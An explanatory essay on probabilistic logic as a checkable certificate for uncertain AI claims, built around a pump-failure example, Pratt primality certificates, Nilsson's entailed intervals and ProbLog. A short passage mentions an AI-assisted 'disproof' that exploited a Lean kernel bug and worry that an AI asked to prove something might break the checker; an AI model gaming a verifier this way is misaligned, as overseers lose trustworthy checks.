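# Probabilistic logic as a checkable certificate for uncertain claims made by AI

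## What a certificate is, and what changes when the claim is uncertain

Probabilistic logic is a family of formal languages that combine logic, which deals with what follows for certain, with probability, which deals with how likely things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) recounts that Augustus De Morgan and George Boole saw a close tie between the two in the mid-nineteenth century. In modern versions, a person writes down facts, rules and numbers, and a program calculates how probable another statement is.

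These languages may also help people check uncertain claims made by AI. AI systems make claims faster than people can check them, and many of these claims are uncertain, such as "this pump will stop this month, with probability 0.22". In mathematics, a person who distrusts an AI can still accept its theorem, because the AI can supply a proof and a fairly small program can check it. Something similar might work for the claim about the pump. The research agenda called Guaranteed Safe AI and a programme at the British funding agency ARIA have a similar aim. It is less clear how much of an uncertain claim a program could check.

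### Hard to find, easy to check

Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, uses a story about the mathematician Frank Cole to show how much harder it can be to find a number's factors than to check them. Cole needed "three years of Sundays" to find the two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1. At a meeting in 1903, he took a few minutes to convince a large audience that they were correct, without speaking, by writing out the value of 2⁶⁷ − 1 and then the product 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

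Cole's factors are a certificate, which is data supplied with a claim that lets a checker confirm the claim without trusting whoever produced it. The producer can use any method to find the answer and the certificate, and the checker then accepts or rejects them. In 1903 the checker was a room of mathematicians; here it is a program. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes how this changes software. An ordinary program returns only an output, and the user has to hope that no bug affected it. A certifying program also returns a witness, and the checker accepts only if the witness proves that the output is correct for the given input, so the program that finds the answer can be as complicated as needed.

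Factors show that a number is composite. It is harder to see what could show that a number is prime, and this was Pratt's discovery. Take 47. The certificate begins with the number 5 and the factorisation 46 = 2 × 23, and the checker works out three remainders on division by 47:

- 5⁴⁶ leaves 1
- 5²³ leaves 46
- 5² leaves 25

The first line shows that 5^46 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 47. If a smaller positive power of 5 also did, the smallest such exponent would divide 23 or 2, and the other two lines rule that out. So the first 46 powers of 5 leave 46 different remainders, none of which shares a factor greater than 1 with 47. There are only 46 nonzero remainders, so no number from 1 to 46 shares such a factor with 47, which makes 47 prime.

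The argument depends on 23 being prime, so the certificate has to contain a smaller certificate for 23, which contains one for 11, which contains one for 5. The chain stops at 2. The full certificate takes 18 lines in Pratt's system, and Pratt proved that a prime *p* never needs more than about 4 log₂ *p* lines. His larger example, 474,397,531, takes 23 lines.

The person checking has to understand why a number that passes these tests must be prime, but doesn't need the separate theorem that every prime has such a certificate. Wimmer and Noschinski (2013), in *Pratt's Primality Certificates*, proved both results in the proof assistant Isabelle and used it to certify primes from published cryptographic standards.

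Primes are no longer the best example of a hard question, because *PRIMES is in P* (Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, 2004) gives an efficient method for deciding whether any number is prime without a certificate. But the method outputs only one word, so someone who doubts the program that ran it has nothing to inspect. *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* (Bowers and Ludäscher) raises the same doubt about an answer from an AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asked whether 474,397,531 is prime, Claude wrote a short program that tried every possible divisor up to about 21,781, and answered yes. When questioned further, it supplied a Pratt certificate, which a sceptic can check with a pocket calculator.

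Certificates now cover much larger results. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes. The proof was found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By the next day several checkers had accepted it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

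### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for someone to rely on a checker's acceptance. It consists of the checking program, the compiler that translated it, the operating system and processor that ran it, and the axioms it starts from.

The usual remedy is to keep the checker small. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's definition of what logicians call the de Bruijn criterion, which is that the program that verifies a proof can be small even if the proof runs to several megabytes. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for proving that machine code is safe, in which the logic, the definition of "safe" and the checker together come to less than 2,700 lines, short enough for a patient person to read. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) argues that reading a simple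 checker can take the place of reading a proof too long for anyone to follow.

A small checker can still have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a conjecture about whole numbers, and Lean's own checker accepted it. The file exploited a programming mistake in the checker and did not disprove the conjecture. A slightly outdated version of a second, independently written checker also accepted it, because of a different mistake. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

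Lean has since gained a checker that comes with its own proof of consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that this still assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent and that the compiler and other software running the checker work correctly. A translation of the checker into a second programming language guards against most faults in that software. The verified checker was built partly out of worry that an AI told to prove something might find it easier to break the checker. Breitner, who built it with Claude, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) having not seen an AI agent try this unasked.

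### What is different about the pump

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A reader who accepts those has no other premises to dispute. A claim about a pump, however, rests on premises such as "the probability of a power cut this month is 0.2". That 0.2 comes from the electricity company's records or somebody's judgement, since no axiom of logic or arithmetic yields it. Even if the checking machinery works perfectly, the number can be wrong, and inspecting the certificate wouldn't reveal the error.

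Adding a premise to a valid proof also never invalidates its conclusion, but new information can change a probability. The pump's 0.22 may become 1 or 0.03 after a call from the electricity company, although the earlier reasoning contained no mistake. Nor can we tell whether 0.22 was right if the pump runs without trouble until the end of the month, because we would expect that most of the time at a probability of 0.22.

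Bowers and Ludäscher met the same difficulty in law. They asked the AI whether a disability-rights campaigner could sue a hotel where she had never meant to stay. From the court briefs it drew up a graph of 40 arguments, with 52 links for one argument attacking another and 40 for one supporting another. It also wrote a checking program, which confirmed that every link joins two arguments on the list. This is a real check, and it would catch a careless producer, but it has almost no bearing on who is right about the law. (The program as printed also announces that the links respect the order in which the briefs were filed. It compares no dates before doing so. Checkers need reading too.)

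### Eight possible worlds

Probability theory deals with uncertain premises by considering every way things could turn out. A model is the set of facts, rules and numbers that together determine or constrain the probabilities. A possible world is one complete assignment of true or false to every basic statement in the model. Each world has a nonnegative weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which it holds. The standard laws follow from these definitions. A statement that is true by logic alone has probability 1, and if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities.

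The pump example has three basic statements: there is a power cut this month (probability 0.2), the seal is worn (0.1), and the staff miss the alarm (0.3). The rule is that the pump stops if there is a power cut, or if the seal is worn and the staff miss the alarm. "The staff miss the alarm" must be true or false even in a month when no alarm sounds, so it is best read as "nobody is where they could hear it".

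Three statements give eight worlds, and three probabilities are too few to determine the eight weights. The usual way to determine them is to assume that the statements are independent. Two statements are independent when the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, so learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. If the three statements about the pump are independent in every combination, each world's weight is the product of three probabilities, one for each statement. For example, the world with a power cut, a sound seal and a missed alarm has weight 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.054.

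| Power cut | Seal worn | Alarm missed | Weight | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.006 | stops |
| yes | yes | no | 0.014 | stops |
| yes | no | yes | 0.054 | stops |
| yes | no | no | 0.126 | stops |
| no | yes | yes | 0.024 | stops |
| no | yes | no | 0.056 | runs |
| no | no | yes | 0.216 | runs |
| no | no | no | 0.504 | runs |

The probabilities of the five worlds in which the pump stops add up to 0.224. A shorter calculation gives the same number. The pump keeps running only if there is no power cut (0.8) and the worn seal and the missed alarm do not occur together (1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97), so the probability that it stops is 1 − 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.224.

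We use conditional probability to account for new evidence. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, provided that B's probability is not zero. In the table, this means removing the worlds where B is false and scaling up the weights of the rest until they add to 1. Suppose an engineer opens the pump and finds the seal worn. Four worlds remain, with a total weight of 0.1, and the pump stops in three of them, which together weigh 0.044. The probability that the pump stops therefore rises from 0.224 to 0.044 / 0.1, or 0.44. The same rule gives the probability of a cause given its effect. If the pump has stopped, the probability that there was a power cut is 0.2 / 0.224, or about 0.89.

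Independence is a premise about the world like the others, but it is easier to overlook because it looks like a technical convenience. Suppose a worn seal makes so much noise that the staff never hear the alarm. The seal can still be worn with probability 0.1, the staff can still miss the alarm with probability 0.3 overall, and power cuts can still be independent of both. The probability that the pump stops is now 0.28.

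### What there is to check

Somebody who receives the figure 0.224 with this table attached might want four separate things checked.

One question is whether the premises, including independence, are true. That depends partly on what the numbers mean. The 0.2 could be a frequency, such as the share of months with a power cut, or someone's degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the formal systems fit either reading. The arithmetic is the same for both, but a third party should ask for different evidence depending on which one is meant.

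Another question is whether the formal text means the same thing as the claim. Pollack separates this from whether a proof follows the rules, and holds that a machine cannot answer it because one side of the comparison is informal. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, a successful check shows that the formal statement has a proof, but not that anyone meant to prove that statement. Mathematicians run into this problem regularly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it lets the numbers be zero. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, the post also counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The Riemann hypothesis was a lucky case, since *Formalizing zeta and L-functions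 in Lean* (2025) had presented a formal statement of it before anyone had a proof.

No library contains a vetted definition of a pump stopping, and a small mistake in formalising one can make the result wrong. "The pump stops if there is a power cut or the seal is worn and the staff miss the alarm" can also be read as requiring a missed alarm in every case. Under that reading, the same three numbers give a probability of 0.084, and a checker would accept that calculation too.

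Another thing to check is whether the number follows from the premises. This is the part most like Pratt's certificate. It is trivial for the pump, since anyone can multiply out eight rows and add five of them. But thirty basic statements would make more than a billion rows, so larger models need a different kind of certificate, one that shows that a count is correct without listing everything counted.

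The last thing to check is whether small errors in the numbers would change the answer much, a check that a mathematical proof does not need. If the probability of a power cut is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the pump stops with probability 0.27. An error of the same size in the figure for the seal, 0.15 instead of 0.1, changes the answer only to 0.236.

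## Proving bounds on a probability from the premises alone

The pump's 0.224 depends on independence, a premise that often nobody has tested. Without it, the three remaining figures only narrow the probability to between 0.2 and 0.3. This range is the claim's entailed interval, the narrowest range for its probability that follows from the stated premises alone.

Boole posed the general problem in 1854. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, quotes Boole's view that the purpose of probability theory is to find the probability of an event from the probabilities of other events connected with it. Boole also looked for "conditions of possible experience", the requirements that a set of probabilities must meet to all hold at once. In 1965 Theodore Hailperin turned both questions into linear programs. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum whose variables must satisfy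 linear equations and inequalities. Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues (1999), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities*, list several researchers who arrived at the same formulation, including Nils Nilsson, whose paper made the subject popular in AI.

### Nilsson's table of worlds

Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, begins with a list of sentences and works out which combinations of true and false are logically possible. Take the sentences "P", "P implies Q" and "Q". In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Three sentences have eight combinations of truth values, but only four of them are free of contradiction (1 stands for true and 0 for false):

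| Sentence | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P implies Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The twelve entries form a matrix V. If w is the column of the four worlds' weights and Π is the column of the three sentences' probabilities, then Π = Vw. The equation adds up weights as we did in the pump's table, but independence gave us the weights of the pump's eight worlds, and here the weights are unknown. The probabilities of P and "P implies Q" restrict the weights, which in turn restrict the probability of Q.

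The restriction is easy to work out. The probability of P is w₁ + w₂, and the probability of "P implies Q" is w₁ + w₃ + w₄. Together they come to 1 + w₁, because the four weights add up to 1 and w₁ occurs twice. The probability of Q is w₁ + w₃, which is at least w₁ and at most w₁ + w₃ + w₄. Hence

p(P implies Q) + p(P) − 1 ≤ p(Q) ≤ p(P implies Q).

The probability of Q equals its lower bound when w₃ is zero and its upper bound when w₄ is zero. If both premises are certain, both bounds equal 1, and the result is modus ponens, the rule for inferring Q from P and "P implies Q". If P has probability 0.8 and the implication has probability 0.9, the probability of Q lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

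The same inequality can show that a set of probabilities is inconsistent. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) ask whether A can have probability 0.8, B 0.3 and "A implies B" 0.6. They cannot, because the probabilities of A and "A implies B" require B to have a probability of at least 0.4.

An expert who says "if P, then Q, with probability 0.9" more likely means that Q follows in nine out of ten cases where P happens, which is a conditional probability, than Nilsson's implication. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so "a power cut implies X" has probability at least 0.8 for any X, because 80% of months have no power cut. If P has probability 0.8, the formula that Hansen and colleagues derive for the conditional reading puts the probability of Q between 0.72 and 0.92. A checker would accept a correct calculation for either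 reading.

### The pump without independence

For the pump, two extreme ways of distributing the weights both give probabilities of 0.2 for a power cut, 0.1 for a worn seal and 0.3 for a missed alarm.

| Power cut | Seal worn | Alarm missed | Pump | Weight, lowest case | Weight, highest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | stops | 0.1 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | stops | 0.1 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | stops | 0 | 0.2 |
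| no | yes | yes | stops | 0 | 0.1 |
| no | no | yes | runs | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| no | no | no | runs | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The probability that the pump stops is lowest, at 0.2, when the seal is worn only in months with a power cut, which would have stopped the pump anyway. It is highest, at 0.3, when the seal is never worn in the same month as a power cut and the staff always miss the alarm when the seal is worn. Mixing the two columns in different proportions gives every value in between.

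No other distribution can go outside these limits. The pump stops in every world with a power cut, so the probability that it stops is at least 0.2. The upper limit can be proved by counting true as 1 and false as 0. The pump never stops without a power cut or a worn seal, so in every world the value of "stops" is at most the value of "power cut" plus the value of "seal worn". An inequality that holds in every world also holds for the weighted average over all worlds, whatever the weights are. So the probability that the pump stops is at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

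An entailed interval has an advantage over a single probability such as the 0.224 because, like a mathematical proof, it remains valid when premises are added. Nilsson points out that an extra premise can only exclude distributions, so the interval may shrink but cannot extend beyond its old limits. If we add the earlier case in which the worn seal drowns out the alarm, with power cuts independent of both, the interval narrows to 0.28, which was already inside it. A call from the electricity company, however, replaces the 0.2 instead of adding a premise, so the calculation has to start again.

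Nilsson also describes a way to choose a single probability when the premises allow a range. It uses the distribution with maximum entropy, which adds the least information to the premises. For Q in the example above, this gives 0.8, halfway between the bounds. For the pump it gives 0.224 again, because with only these three figures the maximum-entropy distribution is the independent one. A reader who doubts independence therefore has no reason to accept 0.224 when it is calculated this way.

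### What a checker can confirm

Each weight column in the pump's table is a certificate. It has four nonzero weights, which a checker can add up in a few steps to confirm that they reproduce the three premises and give 0.2 or 0.3 for the pump. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that a certificate this short always exists if the probabilities are coherent, meaning that some distribution on possible worlds produces all of them. For *m* coherent probabilities, a distribution on at most *m* + 1 worlds produces them all. With 500 premises about 1,000 basic statements, the checker evaluates the premises in at most 501 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible worlds.

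Finding the witness may be very hard, as finding Cole's factors was. The problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast general method for any of these hardest problems. It remains NP-complete even when each sentence joins at most two basic statements with "or", a case that is easy in ordinary logic.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove this with a puzzle in which the points of a network must be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Each point gets three statements, "red", "green" and "blue", with probability 1/3 each. Other sentences, with probability 1, rule out two colours on one point and the same colour on linked points. If these probabilities are coherent, every world with positive weight is a correct colouring. Conversely, rotating the colours of a correct colouring gives two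 more, and a weight of 1/3 on each of the three reproduces all the probabilities. A fast test for coherence would therefore also be a fast test for whether any such puzzle has a solution.

A certificate for a bound should include a witness of coherence, which shows that the premises could all be true together. Any bound follows from contradictory premises, so without the witness a producer could "prove" that the pump is safe by including two figures that cannot both be right. The witness does not show that the premises are true. Preto, Fermé and Finger (2022), in *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria*, study an outsider who assigns probabilities to players' moves in a game, and warn that these probabilities may be coherent and still far from reality.

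The upper bound itself has a different certificate, a list of coefficients. For the pump, these are 1 for the power cut, 1 for the worn seal and 0 for the missed alarm. The checker multiplies each premise's probability by its coefficient and adds the results, which gives 0.3. It must also confirm that "stops" is at most "power cut" plus "seal worn" in every world. Linear programming theory guarantees that, for coherent premises, some list of coefficients (sometimes with a constant added) gives the exact end of the entailed interval.

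Coefficients can also prove that premises are incoherent. In an example from Finger, a doctor thinks a disease appears only in people who have at least two of three genes, and each gene occurs in 60% of patients. The average patient then has 1.8 of the genes, which is impossible if every patient has at least two, so the hypothesis and the data cannot both be right.

Checking that no world violates the inequality took one sentence for the pump, but it can take an enormous amount of work. A world violates the inequality if the coefficients of its true sentences add up to more than a certain limit. Georgakopoulos and colleagues identify the search for such a world with a problem called MAXSAT, which is also NP-complete. One violating world refutes a proposed bound, but to establish the bound, the producer must prove that no such world exists among perhaps billions. Nobody knows a kind of proof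 that is short in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

In practice, larger problems have been solved than this suggests. Nilsson expected direct methods to become impractical at about a dozen sentences, but Hansen and colleagues report solving problems with up to 500 on a 1990s workstation. Their technique, column generation, works with a small set of worlds and repeatedly searches for one more that would improve the answer. Fast heuristics find most of the new worlds. The last search has to be exact because it must establish that no improving world is left, which is also what the certificate for a bound has to prove. Hansen and colleagues found that this search did not take too long, because most coefficients turn out to be zero, like the alarm's. They measured the time to find a solution, not the length of a written proof, but a bound with few nonzero coefficients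 leaves a checker with fewer premises to consider.

A producer can also offer a wider interval with an easier proof. According to *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021), a large body of research replaces Hailperin's program with a smaller one that gives a valid bound, though it may not be the tightest. But Preto and colleagues prove, in their work on games, that no efficient method can approximate the bounds as closely as one likes unless P = NP. That equality would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

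A valid bound may not be the tightest one the premises allow. R-universe's *Probability bounds of logical expressions*, a guide to a software package that computes entailed intervals, states that if *a* has probability at most 0.3, then "not *a*" must have probability at least 0.3. This is true, and a checker would accept it, but "at least 0.7" also follows, so the 0.3 is probably a slip. A producer who wants to show that an interval is the narrowest possible needs both kinds of certificate, the coefficients to prove that no distribution falls outside the interval and a short list of worlds to prove that each endpoint is reached by some distribution.

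### Proofs a person can follow

Frisch and Haddawy (1992), in *Anytime Deduction for Probabilistic Logic*, complain that Nilsson's procedure does not produce "a proof in the usual sense". It returns the right interval, but no line of reasoning that would explain the result to a person. It also must find every consistent combination of truth values before it gives any answer. In first-order logic, which has general statements such as "every pump has a seal", no program can do this in all cases.

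A system for writing ordinary proofs about probabilities already existed. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, turned the part of Nilsson's logic without general statements into a formal language with axioms. Halpern and Pucella (2002), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, describe the 1990 version. Besides ordinary logic and the rules for linear inequalities, it has axioms about probability. A logically true statement has probability 1 and a logically false one 0, no probability is negative, and equivalent statements have equal probabilities. The remaining axiom is p(A and B) + p(A and not B) = p(A). Fagin and colleagues proved that these axioms are complete, meaning that every statement in the language that holds under every distribution has a proof.

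The pump's upper bound takes three steps:

- The probability of "stops" is the probability of "stops and power cut" plus that of "stops and no power cut".
- "Stops and power cut" is equivalent to "power cut", which has probability 0.2.
- "Stops and no power cut" is equivalent to "seal worn, alarm missed and no power cut". This is one part of "seal worn", so its probability is at most 0.1.

The axioms are complete, but proofs from them can still be long, because a proof, like a list of coefficients, has to exclude every world that would violate the bound.

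Frisch and Haddawy offer 32 rules that work directly on intervals. Two of them are enough for the pump. Suppose the probability of A lies between *x* and *y*, and that of B between *u* and *v*. Then:

- "A and B" lies between *x* + *u* − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of *y* and *v*.
- "A or B" lies between the larger of *x* and *u* and the sum *y* + *v* (or 1, if that is more).

The rule for "and" puts the probability of "seal worn and alarm missed" between 0 and 0.1. The rule for "or" combines this with the power cut's probability of 0.2 to give [0.2, 0.3]. A very small checker can verify each step, and an engineer can read the whole derivation.

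A program can apply the rules in any order and stop at any time. It starts with the interval [0, 1] for the claim, and each time it derives another interval, it keeps only the overlap with its current one. One of Frisch and Haddawy's examples has four premises: B certainly implies A, A certainly implies C, B has probability 0.2, and C has probability 0.6. A must be at least as probable as B, so the program narrows the interval for A to [0.2, 1]. A also can't be more probable than C, which gives [0, 0.6], and the overlap is [0.2, 0.6]. If the program stops after the first step, its interval is wider but still correct.

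The program may not be able to tell when it has reached the narrowest interval. Given that A has a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and that A implies A, which is always true, one rule derives only that A's probability is between 0.5 and 1, because the rule does not account for A appearing twice. The order of the steps can also change the result. In another example, A makes both B and C likely, and the goal is a bound on "B and C". The program gets a lower limit of 0 if it bounds B and C separately and then combines them, but 0.3 if it first derives that A implies "B and C". Frisch and Haddawy prove that five of their rules always find the narrowest interval when all implications are certain and connect single basic statements, and the goal is also a single basic statement. They do not claim this for the whole set of rules.

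The system also helps a reader check for hidden assumptions of independence. It has six more rules that deal with independence, and most of them can be used only if the proof's premises state that particular statements are independent. A proof of 0.224 for the pump would have to include the premises that a worn seal is independent of a missed alarm and that a power cut is independent of the two occurring together. A reader can remove either premise to see how it affects the result. The interval is [0.2, 0.28] without the first and [0.2, 0.23] without the second.

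### The cost of assuming less

The pump's interval, [0.2, 0.3], is narrow enough to be useful. If a repair is worth its price whenever the probability of a stop is above 0.15, then the repair is worthwhile, and no assumption about independence is needed. If the threshold is 0.25, the interval leaves the decision open. Frisch and Haddawy suggest using their method this way for planning, with a program that narrows the bounds on the value of each plan and can stop at any point and return the plans it hasn't ruled out.

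The guaranteed minimum probability of a conclusion falls as an argument gains uncertain premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem of Patrick Suppes, later developed by Ernest Adams, that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. A statement's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. Ten premises with probability 0.95 each therefore guarantee a probability of only 0.5 that all ten are true. If the premises were independent, that probability would be about 0.60. With twenty such premises, the guarantee falls to 0, while independence would still give about 0.36.

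The conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties when the premises are consistent with each other and the argument needs every one of them, so the theorem's bound is not too loose. In the worst case for the ten premises, no two are false in the same world, so their uncertainties add up. Each premise added to a chain of reasoning can add its full uncertainty to the conclusion, even if a checker confirms every step.

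Redundant premises lower the upper bound on a conclusion's uncertainty. Suppose a conclusion needs premise *p* and at least one of *q* and *r*, where *p* has uncertainty 1/11 and the other two have 2/11 each. Adding all three uncertainties gives a bound of 5/11. But the conclusion fails only if *p* is false or if *q* and *r* are both false, so its uncertainty is at most 3/11. Adams and H. P. Levine proved a general version of this, which gives less weight to a premise that others can replace and none to a premise that the argument doesn't need.

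Conditional probabilities can widen the interval even with few premises. Frisch and Haddawy ask how likely it is that a person with a fever has a cold or the flu. Their premises are that 1% of people have the flu, 5% have a cold and 5–10% have a fever, and that a fever occurs in 80–90% of flu cases and 30–40% of colds. The narrowest interval that follows is [0.15, 0.58]. A doctor would learn something from this, though perhaps less than they would expect from five statistics.

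The pump example gives a more extreme result. Once the engineer finds the seal worn, the probability of a stop is 0.44 if the events are independent, but without that assumption the entailed interval is [0, 1]. The three original figures are compatible with worn seals always coinciding with missed alarms, in which case the pump is sure to stop, and also with worn seals occurring only when the staff hear the alarm and the power stays on, in which case it is sure to run. A narrower interval requires another premise about how these events are related, and many languages in practical use supply one by assuming independence from the start.

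## Languages that yield a single number: ProbLog, Markov logic and probabilistic soft logic

In ProbLog, a programming language that researchers at KU Leuven released in 2007, the pump example takes five lines:

```
0.2::power_cut.
0.1::seal_worn.
0.3::alarm_missed.
stops :- power_cut.
stops :- seal_worn, alarm_missed.
```

The first three lines are probabilistic facts, which are basic statements with a probability attached. The other two are rules, in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". If a user asks for the probability of "stops", ProbLog returns 0.224. The program has no line declaring independence because ProbLog treats all probabilistic facts as independent.

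### From a program to a distribution

Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013) explain in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* how such a text determines a distribution. Each probabilistic fact is either kept or discarded, so three facts give eight possible selections. Each selection, together with the rules, is a logic program without probabilities that determines whether the pump stops. For example, if a selection contains a worn seal and a missed alarm but no power cut, the last rule derives "stops".

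The eight selections are the eight possible worlds from the pump's first table, with the same weights, so the answer is again 0.224. Logicians call this way of reading a program the distribution semantics. Taisuke Sato published it in 1995, and several other languages use it.

The answer also depends on the closed-world assumption that anything the rules cannot derive is false, so the pump stops only if one of the two rules applies. Ordinary logic would allow the pump to stop for other reasons, and the same facts would show only that the probability is at least 0.224. A reader therefore has to check that the list of causes is complete. If the motor also burns out in 5% of months, independently of everything else, the program needs another fact and another rule, and the answer rises to 0.263.

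The closed-world assumption also rules out circular support. In an example from Fierens and colleagues, people smoke if they are stressed or if a friend who smokes influences them. If two friends influence each other and neither is stressed, ProbLog concludes that neither smokes. Ordinary logic, with each "if" replaced by "if and only if", would also allow a possible world in which both smoke, each because of the other.

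A reader can usually compare each number in a ProbLog program with evidence, because the 0.2 in "0.2::power_cut", for example, is the probability of a power cut. The number may not be the statement's probability if another line concerns the same statement. Cozman and Mauá (2017) give an example in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* in which the same fact appears once with probability 0.5 and once with 0.6. They treat the two lines as independent choices, so the fact's probability is 0.8. On this reading, if "0.2::power_cut" appeared twice in a program, the probability of a power cut would be 0.36. A checker could prevent this by rejecting any program in which a probabilistic fact appears twice or is also the conclusion of a rule.

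General facts add more independence assumptions. The line "0.1::seal_worn(X)" applies to every pump X, and under the definition in *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025), each pump gets its own independent fact. With ten pumps, the probability that at least one seal is worn is 0.65. If the seals came from one batch and always wore out together, the probability would be 0.1.

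### Adding a common cause

Probabilistic facts have to be independent, but statements that the rules derive from them do not. Suppose that staff shortages make both worn seals and missed alarms more likely. The programmer can add the shortage as a common cause:

```
0.2::power_cut.
0.2::short_staffed.
0.3::worn_if_short.      0.05::worn_if_full.
0.7::missed_if_short.    0.2::missed_if_full.
seal_worn :- short_staffed, worn_if_short.
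seal_worn :- \+short_staffed, worn_if_full.
alarm_missed :- short_staffed, missed_if_short.
alarm_missed :- \+short_staffed, missed_if_full.
stops :- power_cut.
stops :- seal_worn, alarm_missed.
```

The sign "\\+" means "not". The seal is still worn with probability 0.1, which is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, and the staff still miss the alarm with probability 0.3. But the worn seal and the missed alarm now occur together with probability 0.05 instead of 0.03, and the pump stops with probability 0.24.

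The number attached to a fact such as "worn_if_short" is a conditional probability, meaning here that the seal is worn in 30% of the months with a staff shortage. Such facts look odd because they don't describe events that anyone could observe separately. *Value of Information in Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2019) uses the same technique for an X-ray whose result depends on whether the patient has tuberculosis, with one fact for patients who have the disease and another for those who don't.

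Poole explains in *Logic, Knowledge Representation and Bayesian Decision Theory* that this device can translate any Bayesian network, a graph of which statements directly influence which others, with conditional probabilities for each. Any distribution over finitely many true-or-false statements can be written as such a network, so independence doesn't limit which of these distributions a programmer can express. A reader who doubts independence should therefore look for missing common causes. These are easy to overlook because nothing in the five-line program indicates that staffing might matter.

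Common causes are harder to add when a neural network supplies the probabilities. In many neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logic, a network takes an image and outputs a separate probability for each basic statement. The system treats these statements as independent given the image. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual training methods make such systems overconfident and unable to represent uncertainty between several valid options.

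For example, consider a traffic light that never shows red and green together. If a system treats the two lights as independent, the probability that both are on is the product of their probabilities, which is zero only if one of them is zero. The system therefore can't assign zero probability to both lights being on while leaving it uncertain which one is on.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, trained a system on this example and did not find the bias. They attribute the earlier result to training only on examples that obey the rule. But their system was given a clear image of a handwritten 1 or 0 to show whether each light was on or off, so there was little uncertainty to represent. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) argues that independence is too restrictive when the input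 leaves something uncertain, for example when an object blocks part of a self-driving car's view. In such cases, a certificate could contain correct rules and still give a wrong probability.

### Programs with more than one answer

ProbLog accepts a program only if every selection of facts settles each statement as true or false. Rules that use "not" in a circle can break this condition. Cozman and Mauá give an example about a person who either sleeps or works:

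```
0.3::insomnia.
sleep :- \+work, \+insomnia.
work :- \+sleep.
```

With insomnia, the person doesn't sleep and therefore works. Without it, the rules allow two outcomes, sleeping without working and working without sleeping. Each outcome is an answer set, meaning that if we treat every statement outside the set as false, the rules derive exactly the statements in it. The program doesn't determine how to divide the remaining probability of 0.7 between the two outcomes without insomnia.

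The credal semantics, which Cozman and Mauá adopt from work by Thomas Lukasiewicz, allows every possible division and therefore gives an interval. *Probabilistic Answer Set Programming with Discrete and Continuous Random Variables* (2024) defines the lower limit as the total probability of the selections in which the statement belongs to every answer set, and the upper limit as the total for those in which it belongs to at least one. "Sleep" therefore has a probability between 0 and 0.7, and "work" between 0.3 and 1. Unlike the entailed intervals in the previous section, these assume that the facts are independent and leave open only the choice between answer sets.

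The same program can give different results under other semantics. The language P-log divides the probability evenly between answer sets, so "sleep" gets 0.35. The well-founded semantics, which Cozman and Mauá discuss, adds a third truth value, "undefined", and gives "sleep" a 0.7 probability of having that value. A certificate for such a program must therefore state which semantics its producer used.

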